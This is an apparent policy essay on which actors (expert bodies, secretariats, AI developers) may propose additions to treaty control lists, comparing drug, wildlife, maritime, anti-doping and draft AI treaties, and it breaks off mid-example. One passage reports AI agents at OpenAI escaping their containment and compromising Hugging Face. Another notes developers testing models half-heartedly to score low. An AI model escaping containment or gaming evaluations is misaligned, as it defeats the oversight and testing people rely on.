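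External academics who spent a year reviewing the literature for WHO found no evidence of "clinically meaningful public health harms" from use of coca leaf. The committee accepted that chewing coca and drinking coca tea do not appear to pose significant risks, but it advised keeping the leaf in Schedule I because cocaine is easy and profitable to extract from it and the cocaine market is growing fast. WHO announced this in December 2025. Because WHO recommended no change, the commission did not vote.

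Jelsma objects that other articles of the 1961 convention, reinforced by the 1988 convention, would still restrict coca growing and cocaine production if the leaf came off the schedule. He says the committee never explained why removing the leaf would weaken those controls. He also points out that none of the 14 medical experts came from the Andean region or had special expertise on coca, Indigenous knowledge or human rights. WOLA, a human rights group that works on Latin America, said the review exposed "serious flaws in the UN drug scheduling system".

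The treaty's criteria are a better defence of the committee than its forecast about the cocaine market. A substance belongs under the 1961 convention if it is as harmful as the drugs already listed, or if people can convert it into one of them. In a 1954 resolution, which the 2009 draft cites, WHO's member states called on WHO to treat a substance as convertible in doubtful cases. The harmlessness of coca tea therefore does not settle whether coca leaf belongs under the convention. The critics are partly objecting to rules that governments wrote, though those rules do not explain why the committee included no expert on coca.

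WHO chooses which drugs to bring forward and can pick new ones with known victims and no lawful users, so the success of all three of its candidates at this meeting does not show that it is a better proposer than Bolivia. Even with that choice, only six of its eight candidates from October 2024 were placed under control. Bolivia raised a question that had divided governments for decades, and it used its right to start a review, which led to the first full assessment of coca leaf in more than 30 years.

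The committee's most recent meeting, from 19 to 22 October 2026, had a more familiar agenda. WHO's *49th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents* include critical reviews of five new drugs: the opioids cychlorphine, spirochlorphine and etomethazene, and the benzodiazepines desalkylgidazepam and ethylbromazolam. Two anaesthetics, etomidate and medetomidine, were on the agenda only for preliminary review. If WHO recommends controls on any of the five, the commission can vote on them at its next annual session, in March 2027.

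### Expert alerts about AI models

The closest thing to an expert right of initiative for AI is in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which is a law, not a treaty. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm across the EU. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Under Article 52, the company must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet this threshold.

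The Commission can also add a model to the class under Article 52, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The Commission must judge the model against criteria in an annex to the law, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A company must wait at least six months after the designation before asking for reassessment.

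Under Article 90, the panel can raise an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The alert must name a contact at the company and give the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered itself. After informing a board of member state representatives, the Commission may demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. If necessary, it can require the company to restrict the model or take it off the market.

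The Commission "may" act on a warning from the EU panel, but it does not have to investigate or designate anything. A notification from WHO or the INCB, by contrast, always reaches governments. The EU panel also cannot block a designation, since the Commission can designate a model without it. Its influence therefore depends on how embarrassing it would be for the Commission to ignore a reasoned warning. Article 90 has applied only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge whether the mechanism works.

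Another difference from the drug conventions is that a qualified alert concerns a particular model, whereas an AI capability listing would cover every system that reached a threshold. Panel members who noticed the same dangerous skill in five companies' models would need to make a separate case for each. However, an alert about a named model lets the Commission act on it at once.

The United Nations has a panel with a broader membership and less power, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its main task is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report. The founding resolution requires this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger, but recommending that a treaty list a capability would go beyond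 its mandate. The resolution also confines the panel to non-military matters, which would complicate any work on cyberattack or weapons design. A government could still use the panel's findings as evidence in its own proposal.

The argument for an expert proposer is arguably stronger for AI than for drugs. Leading developers are concentrated in a few countries, whose governments would often be proposing limits on their own companies if they proposed listing a capability. Other governments might see the danger but lack the means to demonstrate it. The drug record is of little help here, because the expert bodies' recent successes mostly involve products with no lawful industry.

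Experts would also find it harder to assess AI hazards independently than drug hazards. A forensic laboratory can analyse a seized tablet without the maker's permission, and UNODC's early-warning system depends on such findings. Outside scientists can test an AI model that is on the market, but they can examine an unreleased one only if the developer or a government gives them access. The EU law partly deals with this by letting the Commission request information from a company when the scientific panel gives good reasons for needing it. Without a right to information, an international expert body that could propose additions would mostly learn of capabilities after their release.

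### Accountability to voters

Critics often object that experts with this power answer to no electorate. WHO's Director-General picks the members of the drug committee, which deliberates in confidence, and voters cannot remove them if their proposal harms an industry. Defenders can reply that starting a procedure imposes no lasting duty on anyone, because states still vote on the proposal and can reject it. Many of the governments that vote are not accountable to voters through free elections either.

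This reply works well for the right to propose, but less well when the same experts also decide whether a proposal goes any further. On coca leaf, WHO advised against any change, which left states with nothing to vote on. An unelected committee thereby blocked Bolivia's elected government. The treaty gives WHO the power to propose as well as the power to assess and block, but the democratic objection has more force against the latter.

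Experts who can both propose and assess additions judge their own work, as a secretariat with both powers would. In June 2023 the INCB proposed nine chemicals, and in November it found that its proposal was justified. Governments commented in between, which is a real check, but only if they have the expertise and motive to disagree. A treaty could avoid the problem by letting one expert body propose and another assess. The EU partly does this for AI, since its expert panel raises alerts and the Commission decides how to respond.

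The drug conventions offer little evidence that expert bodies would send governments more proposals than they have time to study. In the 2025 and 2026 rounds, WHO asked the commission to control nine of the more than 1,400 substances that UNODC has recorded.

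## The case for letting a secretariat propose

WHO's drug committee meets for a few days each October, and the commission votes on its recommendations the following March. A secretariat works all year and receives reports from every party, so its staff may notice a pattern that no single government can see and start writing a proposal the same week. None of the treaties described so far lets its own secretariat propose additions. WHO comes closest, but it is a separate organisation with its own members and budget.

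The idea has gone furthest in drafts for AI treaties, mainly because AI training methods improve so quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a limit on computation that had to go through the Chemical Weapons Convention's 14-month procedure would be 3.6 times too loose by the time it took effect. A single invention can also cause a large drop. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about 1.8 years of progress at that rate.

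### Emergency changes in the 2025 draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence.

The draft mostly controls quantities. It bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia processors that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) must be kept in a declared facility. Limiting capabilities directly was the first choice, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

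Under Article III, the draft's secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards through its Director-General. The Executive Council oversees this body, and either of the Council's two initial members, the United States and China, can veto its decisions. The wording is not entirely clear, but an ordinary change seems to stand unless a member vetoes it.

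The Director-General can also make immediate changes if waiting would pose a security risk. These can alter the computation thresholds, the permitted size of undeclared chip clusters, or the boundaries of restricted research, which covers work such as more efficient training methods. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and any member can refuse approval. Ordinary changes, by contrast, apparently take effect if the council does not respond.

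Suppose that on 1 March a whistleblower shows the staff a new training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation. Developers could now use runs of less than 10^22 FLOP, which they do not have to report, to build models that used to require an inspector's approval. The Director-General lowers the reporting threshold to 10^21 FLOP that day, and anyone planning a run above it now needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. During March the staff test models trained with the method and make the case for keeping the change. Either council member can probably veto the change at any point. The lower threshold stays if both members have approved it by 31 March, and the old one returns if either refuses or does nothing.

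According to the paper's calculations, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. Such a cluster could complete four runs of that size during the thirty days, compared with nearly sixty during a 14-month procedure.

The power is less useful for larger runs, because the technical body can already order a pause in any class of monitored runs that shows worrying capabilities, and inspectors can refuse to approve new ones. The power also works better for rules that people can obey at once, such as not starting a run, than for rules about hardware. The draft gives governments 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find their large chip clusters and move them to declared facilities. If the Director-General halved the permitted size of an undeclared cluster, the change would probably lapse before most owners could comply.

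The staff's early warning depends on other provisions in the draft. Before a developer starts a training run above 10^22 FLOP, its government must report the run, including the code and training data. The technical body may then test the resulting model. The OPCW's secretariat had no comparable information about the Novichok agents.

### Other texts on AI

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same thirty-day power but a different council. The council's 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the parties elect. If the council cannot agree on a change within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those voting. With the minimum of ten members present and all of them voting, six could keep an emergency change in force over the objections of both the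 United States and China. This voting rule makes it harder for one country to protect its own companies, but it also gives the United States and China a reason to stay out of the treaty.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), goes further by letting an agency decide on changes to the limits. The parties would review the limits at least once a year in Geneva and negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would then be responsible for adjusting them. The draft gives states no veto over the agency's adjustments and sets no expiry date for them, though the negotiators could add both. States would handle emergencies, and each must have a tested plan for halting a dangerous training run.

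Governments have adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and it gives the secretariat much less power. Under Article 28, proposals to amend it can come from any party, the conference of the parties, or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member states. The Secretary General passes proposals on to the parties but cannot make one, though he or she can convene the conference "whenever necessary", and the conference can then propose an amendment.

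An amendment to the convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one inactive government can delay it indefinitely. The convention has no control list and no faster procedure for technical changes. Each party decides for itself whether some uses of AI should be banned.

| Text | Who may propose a change | Who decides | Emergency change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, through its Director-General | Executive Council, where any member can veto | By the Director-General, for thirty days |
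| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | Technical secretariat, through its Director-General | Executive Council, by majority if it cannot agree | By the Director-General, for thirty days |
| Miotti | Not specified; the parties review the limits yearly | The planned agency | None; states keep their own emergency plans |
| Council of Europe | Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties | Committee of Ministers, then every party | None |

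The first three rows describe changes to limits on computation, and the last describes amendments to the convention itself.

### Finding a state to sponsor a proposal

A technical body that cannot propose additions itself can look for a state to propose them. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) has a written procedure for this.

CITES lists species in appendices. Appendix I has the strictest controls, and Appendix II allows trade under permits. Only parties can propose changes to either, but two expert committees, one for animals and one for plants, periodically review whether listed species are in the right appendix. *Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev. CoP19)*, as revised at the 2022 conference, sets out how a committee's conclusion becomes a proposal.

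If there is money for it, the secretariat or consultants it hires screen species for possible review. The secretariat then asks the countries where the chosen species live whether they support a review, and gives them 60 days to answer. If the committee recommends a change, the secretariat invites those countries to propose it. If none is willing, the secretariat may, at the committee's request, ask the depositary government, Switzerland, to submit the proposal with those countries' comments. Switzerland keeps the treaty's official text and records, and it can propose changes because it is also a party.

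Switzerland, as depositary, submitted five proposals on birds for the 2013 CITES conference at the request of the Animals Committee. They covered the grey junglefowl, two pheasants and two snowcocks, which are large mountain gamebirds. New Zealand had prepared the junglefowl proposal, although the bird lives in India.

The procedure has limits as a model for additions. The reviews cover only species that are already listed, so a committee can recommend moving a species to another appendix, removing it or leaving it alone, but not adding a new one. The sponsorship is also optional. An earlier CITES text required the secretariat to ask the depositary if no other country was willing, whereas the 2016 revision says only that it "may" do so. The 2022 version refers for details to an older resolution that the parties have since replaced, and the replacement omits the relevant provisions. (CITES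 revised the rules again in 2025.)

Switzerland also sponsors additions. CITES's *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025) lists 51 proposals for that year's conference, all from parties. Switzerland co-sponsored two, both to add plants. One covered four species that botanists had moved into the genus *Aloe*, which was already listed. The list does not identify Switzerland as acting as depositary for either proposal, so both may have been ordinary proposals.

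Sponsorship gives a technical body much of what a right of initiative would, but not speed. Proposals for the 2025 conference were due on 27 June, 150 days before it opened. Sponsorship also depends on finding a country that risks little by sponsoring the proposal. Switzerland could sponsor a proposal about pheasants at almost no diplomatic risk, but a small country that sponsored limits on American or Chinese AI companies could expect pressure from those companies' governments.

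### Neutrality, money and mandate

The main objection is that a secretariat that proposes additions could lose its neutrality. Neutrality is a sensitive matter even at the OPCW, where the Director-General only evaluates proposals. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the same staff would test AI models, propose limits based on those tests and coordinate compliance monitoring. A government whose companies lost out could plausibly complain that the staff had produced the evidence for their own proposal.

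The draft partly answers this. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and both countries run their own verification. The governments that decide can therefore check the staff's case. Other parties may get only a summary of the test results. Publishing the reasons for each change would help them, but the draft does not require the Director-General to do so, even for an emergency change. This requirement would be easy to add, as long as the staff could withhold details that would reveal a dangerous training method.

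The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, it permits other parties to respond with sabotage or military force, if necessary and proportionate. An emergency change could therefore turn a lawful training run overnight into possible grounds for an attack. A short grace period for runs already under way would reduce this danger but weaken the emergency power.

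Money is a harder problem, because the council's members pay the technical body's regular budget and decide how to divide the cost. At first, the body would depend entirely on the United States and China. Because the council acts by consensus, neither country could dismiss the Director-General on its own, but either could block a second four-year term. The United States threatened WHO's funding over its coca research, which suggests how a large funder might use such leverage. A Director-General might be most hesitant to propose changes that would hurt American or Chinese developers, and those are probably the changes that matter most.

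The veto does not solve this, because the same two governments hold it. The book's draft does better by having all parties contribute on a scale based on the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling. A low enough ceiling would keep any one country from threatening to withhold most of the budget. The draft also requires a two-thirds vote of the council to remove the Director-General.

Critics can also expect a secretariat to keep extending its own mandate. People whose job is to control a technology may keep finding more of it to control, and each new restriction can justify more staff. Scher and colleagues warn that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit if nobody checked them. Their draft allows this, because the Director-General can create new divisions, and the research division can redefine restricted research as conditions change or when researchers, organisations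 or parties ask it to.

The thirty-day limit is a good safeguard against a single mistake, because a developer can usually resume a paused run. It is weaker against repeated use, because the draft does not expressly stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31. A treaty could prevent this by requiring new evidence for any repeat.

The veto does more to restrain the secretariat, but it protects only the council's members. Every other party would have to obey an emergency change without a vote on it. Each has a representative in the research division, but to seek an amendment to the agreement, it can only send the council a recommendation through the Director-General, and the council may ignore it.

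A treaty could avoid the worst of these dangers by letting the secretariat propose changes but not impose them, even temporarily. The secretariat could still warn governments within days. Governments would then have to act quickly themselves, perhaps under a deadline like the 24 hours in the book's draft.

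## The case for letting AI developers and other private bodies propose

A secretariat that tests AI models depends on access that the developers already have. A company tests a model throughout its training, often for months before release, and outside evaluators can examine the model during that time only if the company gives them access. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In response, OpenAI paused part of its work on its most advanced models.

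A company that pauses alone loses ground to companies that don't. OpenAI says its pause came "at a real competitive cost". Israel National News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the company had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Listing an AI capability would bind every developer in the treaty's member countries. If developers could propose listings, the first to find a dangerous capability could ask for limits on its rivals as well as itself, and it would have less reason to keep the discovery quiet.

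The right to propose would also give developers a lawful way to ask for controls. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law in many countries, even if their motive is safety. They run much less risk if they submit a proposal and let governments decide.

A large American developer can already lobby the US government to propose a listing. A right to propose one itself would matter most when its home government refuses, perhaps because it wants its own industry to stay ahead. The developer could then put its evidence before all the other parties to the treaty.

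Domestic law sometimes gives private people a similar power (anyone can petition the US government to protect a species), but treaties seldom do. The Maritime Labour Convention and UNESCO's convention against doping in sport are two exceptions.

### Shipowners and seafarers

Article XV of the Maritime Labour Convention, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces in a schedule, lets the shipowners' and the seafarers' representatives propose changes to the Code. Both are private groups that sit with governments on the treaty's Special Tripartite Committee. Either group can propose a change alone, but a government needs the support of five ratifying governments or one of the two groups, so proposing a change is harder for a state than for either group.

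The Director-General of the International Labour Organization (ILO) checks only that a proposal meets this rule, then sends it to all ILO members, normally with six months for comments, before the committee votes. Two thirds of the committee must be in favour, including at least half the voting power of each of the governments, the shipowners and the seafarers. Under Article XIII, governments together hold half the votes, and shipowners and seafarers hold a quarter each. Governments therefore cannot pass a proposal by themselves. Shipowners and seafarers have the right to propose, and either group can also block a proposal at the committee stage if more than half of its voting power withholds support.

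Next, the International Labour Conference must approve the change by two thirds of the votes cast. Ratifying governments then usually have two years to object. The change is blocked only if more than 40 per cent of them object and the objectors' fleets make up at least 40 per cent of the ratifying countries' tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after the objection period ends. Even with the shortest periods that Article XV allows for comments and objections, the procedure takes 21 months, plus the wait for meetings. That is 50 per cent longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention's 14 months, and far too slow for AI.

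The committee's meeting in April 2025 illustrates how the groups use their right to propose. Nautilus Federation's *Maritime Labour Convention amendments* (2025), written from the unions' side, counts 16 proposals. Governments made five, the seafarers made five, the shipowners made one, and the latter two groups made five jointly. The table lists the subjects the article picks out, with the results reported in *ILO’s 5th MLC Special Tripartite Committee* (2025).

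| Subject of the proposal | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Recognising seafarers as key workers | Adopted; governments are to ease their travel to and from ships |
| Shore leave | Adopted; no visa needed, and no discrimination by the ship's flag |
| Violence and harassment on board | Adopted; new duties for governments, shipowners and seafarers |
| Repatriation | Adopted; a clearer list of the costs that shipowners must cover |
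| Criminal charges against seafarers | Adopted mainly as references to existing guidelines on fair treatment |
| More hours of rest | Sent to a working group |
| Free training for new technology | No change reported |

The changes should take effect in late 2027. Several require money or effort from shipowners, yet shipowners' associations welcomed the package. BIMCO, which took part in the shipowners' group, said it was "pleased with the outcome" (*Maritime Labour Convention*, 2025), and Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the International Chamber of Shipping also praised the package.

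For hours of rest, the ILO (2025) meeting instead adopted a resolution referring the subject to a joint working group with the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. More rest can mean larger crews, so this proposal was probably among the most expensive for shipowners. They may have used or threatened to use their veto, but governments could also have had doubts. The ITF, the international federation of transport workers' unions, counted even the referral as progress.

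Shipowners may be more inclined to serve their own interests when they propose changes without the seafarers. Haun (2016), in *ICS Coordinates Maritime Employers at ILO Meeting*, reports that the committee agreed that February to a proposal from the shipowners' group to harmonise some of the convention's provisions. The change concerned the certificates that ships must carry and, according to the ITF, allowed a temporary extension of up to five months. It was a sensible administrative change, and it made things easier for the shipowners who had proposed it.

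One proposal is weak evidence, but the joint proposals of 2025 support the same conclusion. Shipowners proposed five changes jointly with the seafarers and only one alone. The maritime precedent therefore supports letting an industry propose changes when the people the rules protect have the same right to propose and the same veto. The AI industry has no obvious counterpart to the seafarers' group.

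### The World Anti-Doping Agency

UNESCO's convention gives its private proposer, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), more power than the shipowners have. WADA keeps a list of substances and methods that athletes may not use, and this list is also an annex to the treaty. Under Article 34, when WADA changes the list, it may write to UNESCO's Director-General, who must send the changes to all parties as proposed amendments to the annex. An amendment passes unless two thirds of the parties object within 45 days, and it takes effect 45 days after the Director-General announces the approval. A party can opt out of the change.

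The convention has roughly 190 parties, so about 127 would have to object within six and a half weeks to stop an amendment. Approval is close to automatic, and the procedure can be over in about three months. The criteria for listing a substance are in WADA's code, outside the treaty. If the parties did reject a change, athletes would still have to obey it, because sports federations apply WADA's list through their own rules.

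States accept this partly because they help run WADA. Although it is a foundation under Swiss private law, governments and the Olympic movement have equal representation on its board and each pay about half its budget. A smaller executive committee, which also has independent members, approves the list each year after governments and sports bodies comment on a draft. Most governments have therefore had a chance to influence a change before it reaches them as a treaty amendment.

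WADA is a poor precedent for giving AI companies a right to propose additions, because the athletes and suppliers its list restricts have little say in it. Sports federations have a commercial interest in avoiding scandals, but governments hold as many seats. The equivalent for AI would be a standards body that governments and developers ran together, with a list of dangerous capabilities that leading companies already observed. A treaty could then adopt that list quickly. Such a body would still be open to pressure from its funders. The United States, for example, withheld its 2024 contribution to WADA in a dispute over how the agency had handled positive tests by Chinese swimmers.

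### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

AI developers have begun to propose limits, though there is no treaty to add them to. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask all leading labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

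Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to tell when a model is approaching a threshold. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity that any lab's model could have.

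Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure the week before and published the company's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". This is some evidence that a developer will give up valuable information in the hope of getting a shared rule.

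Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures in return and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that a complete system for pacing AI development would need to mitigate its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A lab at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without changing their loss.

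Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this gap from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose about 52 per cent as fast as scores at the frontier of such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

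OpenAI's text is incomplete as a proposal for a control list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set out what happens if a lab breaks the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) is harsher, calling it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposed measure also tracks general ability, whereas an AI capability listing would name a particular skill.

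Some of these gaps exist because there was no treaty body to receive the proposal. Such a body would have sent back a dossier without a threshold, and governments would have had to answer a complete one by a deadline. Currently, other labs can ignore the proposal without consequence. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki also want a body of roughly this kind, an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced models if necessary.

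The exchange also slightly strengthens the case for letting several developers take part. Kaplan set out the measure's weaknesses within about two weeks of its publication, using figures that only a rival lab could have supplied. Few environment ministries could do that for an AI proposal.

### A right to propose and a duty to notify

A developer with a right to propose can choose whether to ask for a new rule, while one with a duty to notify must give the authorities information, whatever it thinks they should do. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty on companies whose general-purpose models reach its computation threshold for systemic risk.

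The company asks for nothing when it notifies, and Article 52 even lets it argue in the same notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, though the Commission can reject the argument. Any extra duties that follow apply only to that model and not to a rival's, so notifying does not help a company that fears acting alone. The Commission can fine a company that fails to notify up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

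The duty has the advantage that the company does not choose when it applies. Computation is easy to count, and a developer usually knows before training starts how much it will use. But this also makes the duty narrow. If a company finds that a model it has already notified is unexpectedly good at cyberattacks, Article 52 does not require a second notification. (The law separately requires companies to assess risks and report serious incidents.)

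A treaty could instead require developers to report to all parties, or to the secretariat, when a model first shows a skill from a broad class such as cyberattack or weapons design. Any government could then use the report to propose a listing. If that duty worked well, a separate right for developers to propose listings would add fairly little, mainly a draft entry written by people who understood the technology. But the duty would be hard to enforce, because a company that tests carelessly can miss such a skill and have nothing to report. A right to propose needs no enforcement, so it may be easier to get into a treaty.

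### Raising rivals' costs

Critics of industry proposals suspect that companies will ask for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. For example, a developer that sells access to its models only through its own servers can watch for misuse and block it. It might propose listing a certain level of skill at designing viruses and requiring constant monitoring of every system that reaches that level. The developer already monitors its models, so the listing would change little for it. A rival that lets customers download its models cannot monitor them and would have to stop releasing its best ones.

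A self-interested proposal might still be right. Russia probably had tactical motives for proposing five groups of chemicals for the Chemical Weapons Convention's list, but four of them belonged there. Governments can judge whether a skill is dangerous without knowing why a company proposed it. Motive matters more when governments choose the controls, because a costly requirement can shut out competitors without making anyone safer.

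Giving the right to propose to a group of developers would help, because firms that a proposal would hurt could argue against it inside the group. How much it helps depends on the membership. According to Haun, the shipowners' side drew on more than 20 national associations in 2016. A group of leading AI developers might have fewer than ten members, nearly all American or Chinese, and they could agree on rules that burden start-ups and developers of downloadable models. A better group would admit any company that would have to comply with a listing, and would let a dissenting minority attach its reasons to the proposal.

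State co-sponsorship offers weaker protection if the company's home government can be the sponsor. The US government might willingly sponsor an American company's request for a rule that would mostly hurt Chinese companies, and the Chinese government might do the reverse. A treaty could require a sponsor from another region, much as the Rotterdam Convention requires reports from two regions. This would filter out national favouritism, and a company whose home government was reluctant could still look for a sponsor elsewhere. But it would be slower, and a small country might be afraid to sponsor limits on powerful companies.

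Disclosure of interests helps less here, since governments can usually guess who would gain from a proposal, but it would be more useful if it covered lobbying. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, welcomed some of OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reports but told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI executives were also behind Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Brockman, who co-signed the November proposal, is a major donor to the fund. The proposal may still be sincere, but governments considering a company's request for strict international limits should know whether the company is opposing strict limits at home.

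### Steering the list away from one's own products

A company could also use the right to get a weak entry adopted before somebody proposes a strong one. The invented entry on cyberattacks applied to systems that succeed in at least 20 of 100 trials. A developer whose model succeeds in 15 would favor that threshold, particularly if a competitor's model succeeds in 25. It could achieve the same effect less visibly by how it chooses the test or words an exemption.

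Perplexity shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. A limit on loss would most restrict a lab that relied on the first stage of training, and least restrict one that was strong in reinforcement learning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the measure for its own benefit, and it published its figures, which made that easier for others to check. A less open company could propose a measure that suited it and withhold the figures.

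Disclosure is the best safeguard against this. A treaty could require a developer to report in its dossier how all its models, including unreleased ones, scored on the proposed test, and which of its products would fall just below the threshold. A developer could still test its models half-heartedly to get low scores, so an independent tester would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

A group right would also help, because competitors are well placed to see which measures are easy to game. However, they would be less likely to object to a weakness that suited all of them, such as an exemption for models that companies use only internally. A co-sponsoring government could catch some of these problems if it had its own AI testers, but most governments would have to take the company's word on the technical points.

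Whether governments can amend a proposal also matters. Members of the maritime committee sometimes amend one to reach a compromise, according to Nautilus Federation. If governments could do the same with a developer's proposal, they could lower a threshold from 20 successes to 10, and the developer would have gained little from proposing 20. Under the anti-doping convention, the parties can only object to WADA's changes or opt out of them. That rule would work badly if companies could propose entries, because a company could leave governments to choose between a weak entry and none.

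### Staying silent

The hardest objection to answer is that companies will not use their right to propose when it matters most. If only one developer's model has a profitable and dangerous skill, a listing would at first restrict only that developer. The argument that a listing also binds rivals does not apply until they catch up. Even then, the developer may prefer to keep selling the product for another year.

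Developers have spoken publicly about the risks of AI in general. In September, Axios reported, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI has asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. But these statements concern the whole industry. A company would have much more to lose by asking a treaty body to restrict a specific skill that its next product depends on.

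Giving the right to propose only to a group makes silence more likely, because a developer that wants to speak must first persuade its competitors, several of which may be about to sell the same skill. Requiring a state sponsor adds another point at which a proposal can fail. Disclosure rules have no effect until a proposal exists, and heavy ones may discourage companies from making any. These safeguards against self-serving proposals therefore also reduce the number of useful ones somewhat. A treaty could lessen this problem by letting a single company submit evidence in confidence, while allowing only the group to submit a formal proposal.

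Another remedy, taken from the maritime treaty, is to give a second group the same right. AI companies' staff would be the closest match to the seafarers. They learn of a new capability when the company does, and some have been willing to speak out together, as in the July 2026 appeal Constantin mentions from 1,134 people who work at OpenAI and other AI companies. Many staff own shares in their employers and have signed confidentiality agreements, so they would need legal protection to use such a right. Even then, they would be less independent of their companies than a seafarers' union is of a shipping line.

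Only a duty to notify directly addresses the problem of developers staying silent about dangerous capabilities. It would also make their right to propose more useful, because a company that already has to report such a capability loses little by asking for the same limits on everyone else.

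## Whether the proposer matters if states still decide

States keep the final vote under nearly every arrangement described so far, whoever makes the proposal. People who want to let experts, secretariats or companies propose additions can therefore argue that states would lose nothing, because a government can vote against a proposal it dislikes. Critics reply that whoever chooses what goes to a vote has already settled much of the result. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in local referendums and legislatures, and their models help show when the critics are right.

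### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) discusses school budgets. In Oregon, a school board that wanted to spend more than a legal base amount had to ask the voters. If they refused, spending fell back to the base, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and was zero in many districts. Voters could choose only between the board's budget and the base, so they could not vote for a moderate budget unless the board proposed one.

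A board that wants to spend as much as possible will therefore ask for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback. This has an odd consequence. The lower the fallback, the more the voters will approve, because refusing hurts them more. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a small base from 1916 would end up spending more than similar districts with a large one. (They were still working on a test of this when they published.)

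If states don't adopt a proposal to add an item to a treaty's control list, the item usually stays uncontrolled. A sole proposer therefore has the most power over the items that governments are most afraid to leave uncontrolled.

### A worked example

Suppose controls on an item can range in strictness from 0 (none) to 10 (a total ban), and the current rule is 0. Each actor has an ideal level and prefers outcomes closer to it. If the voting states are ordered from most lenient to strictest, the middle state decides a majority vote, because when it supports a proposal, so does every state on one side of it. Suppose the middle state's ideal level is 3.

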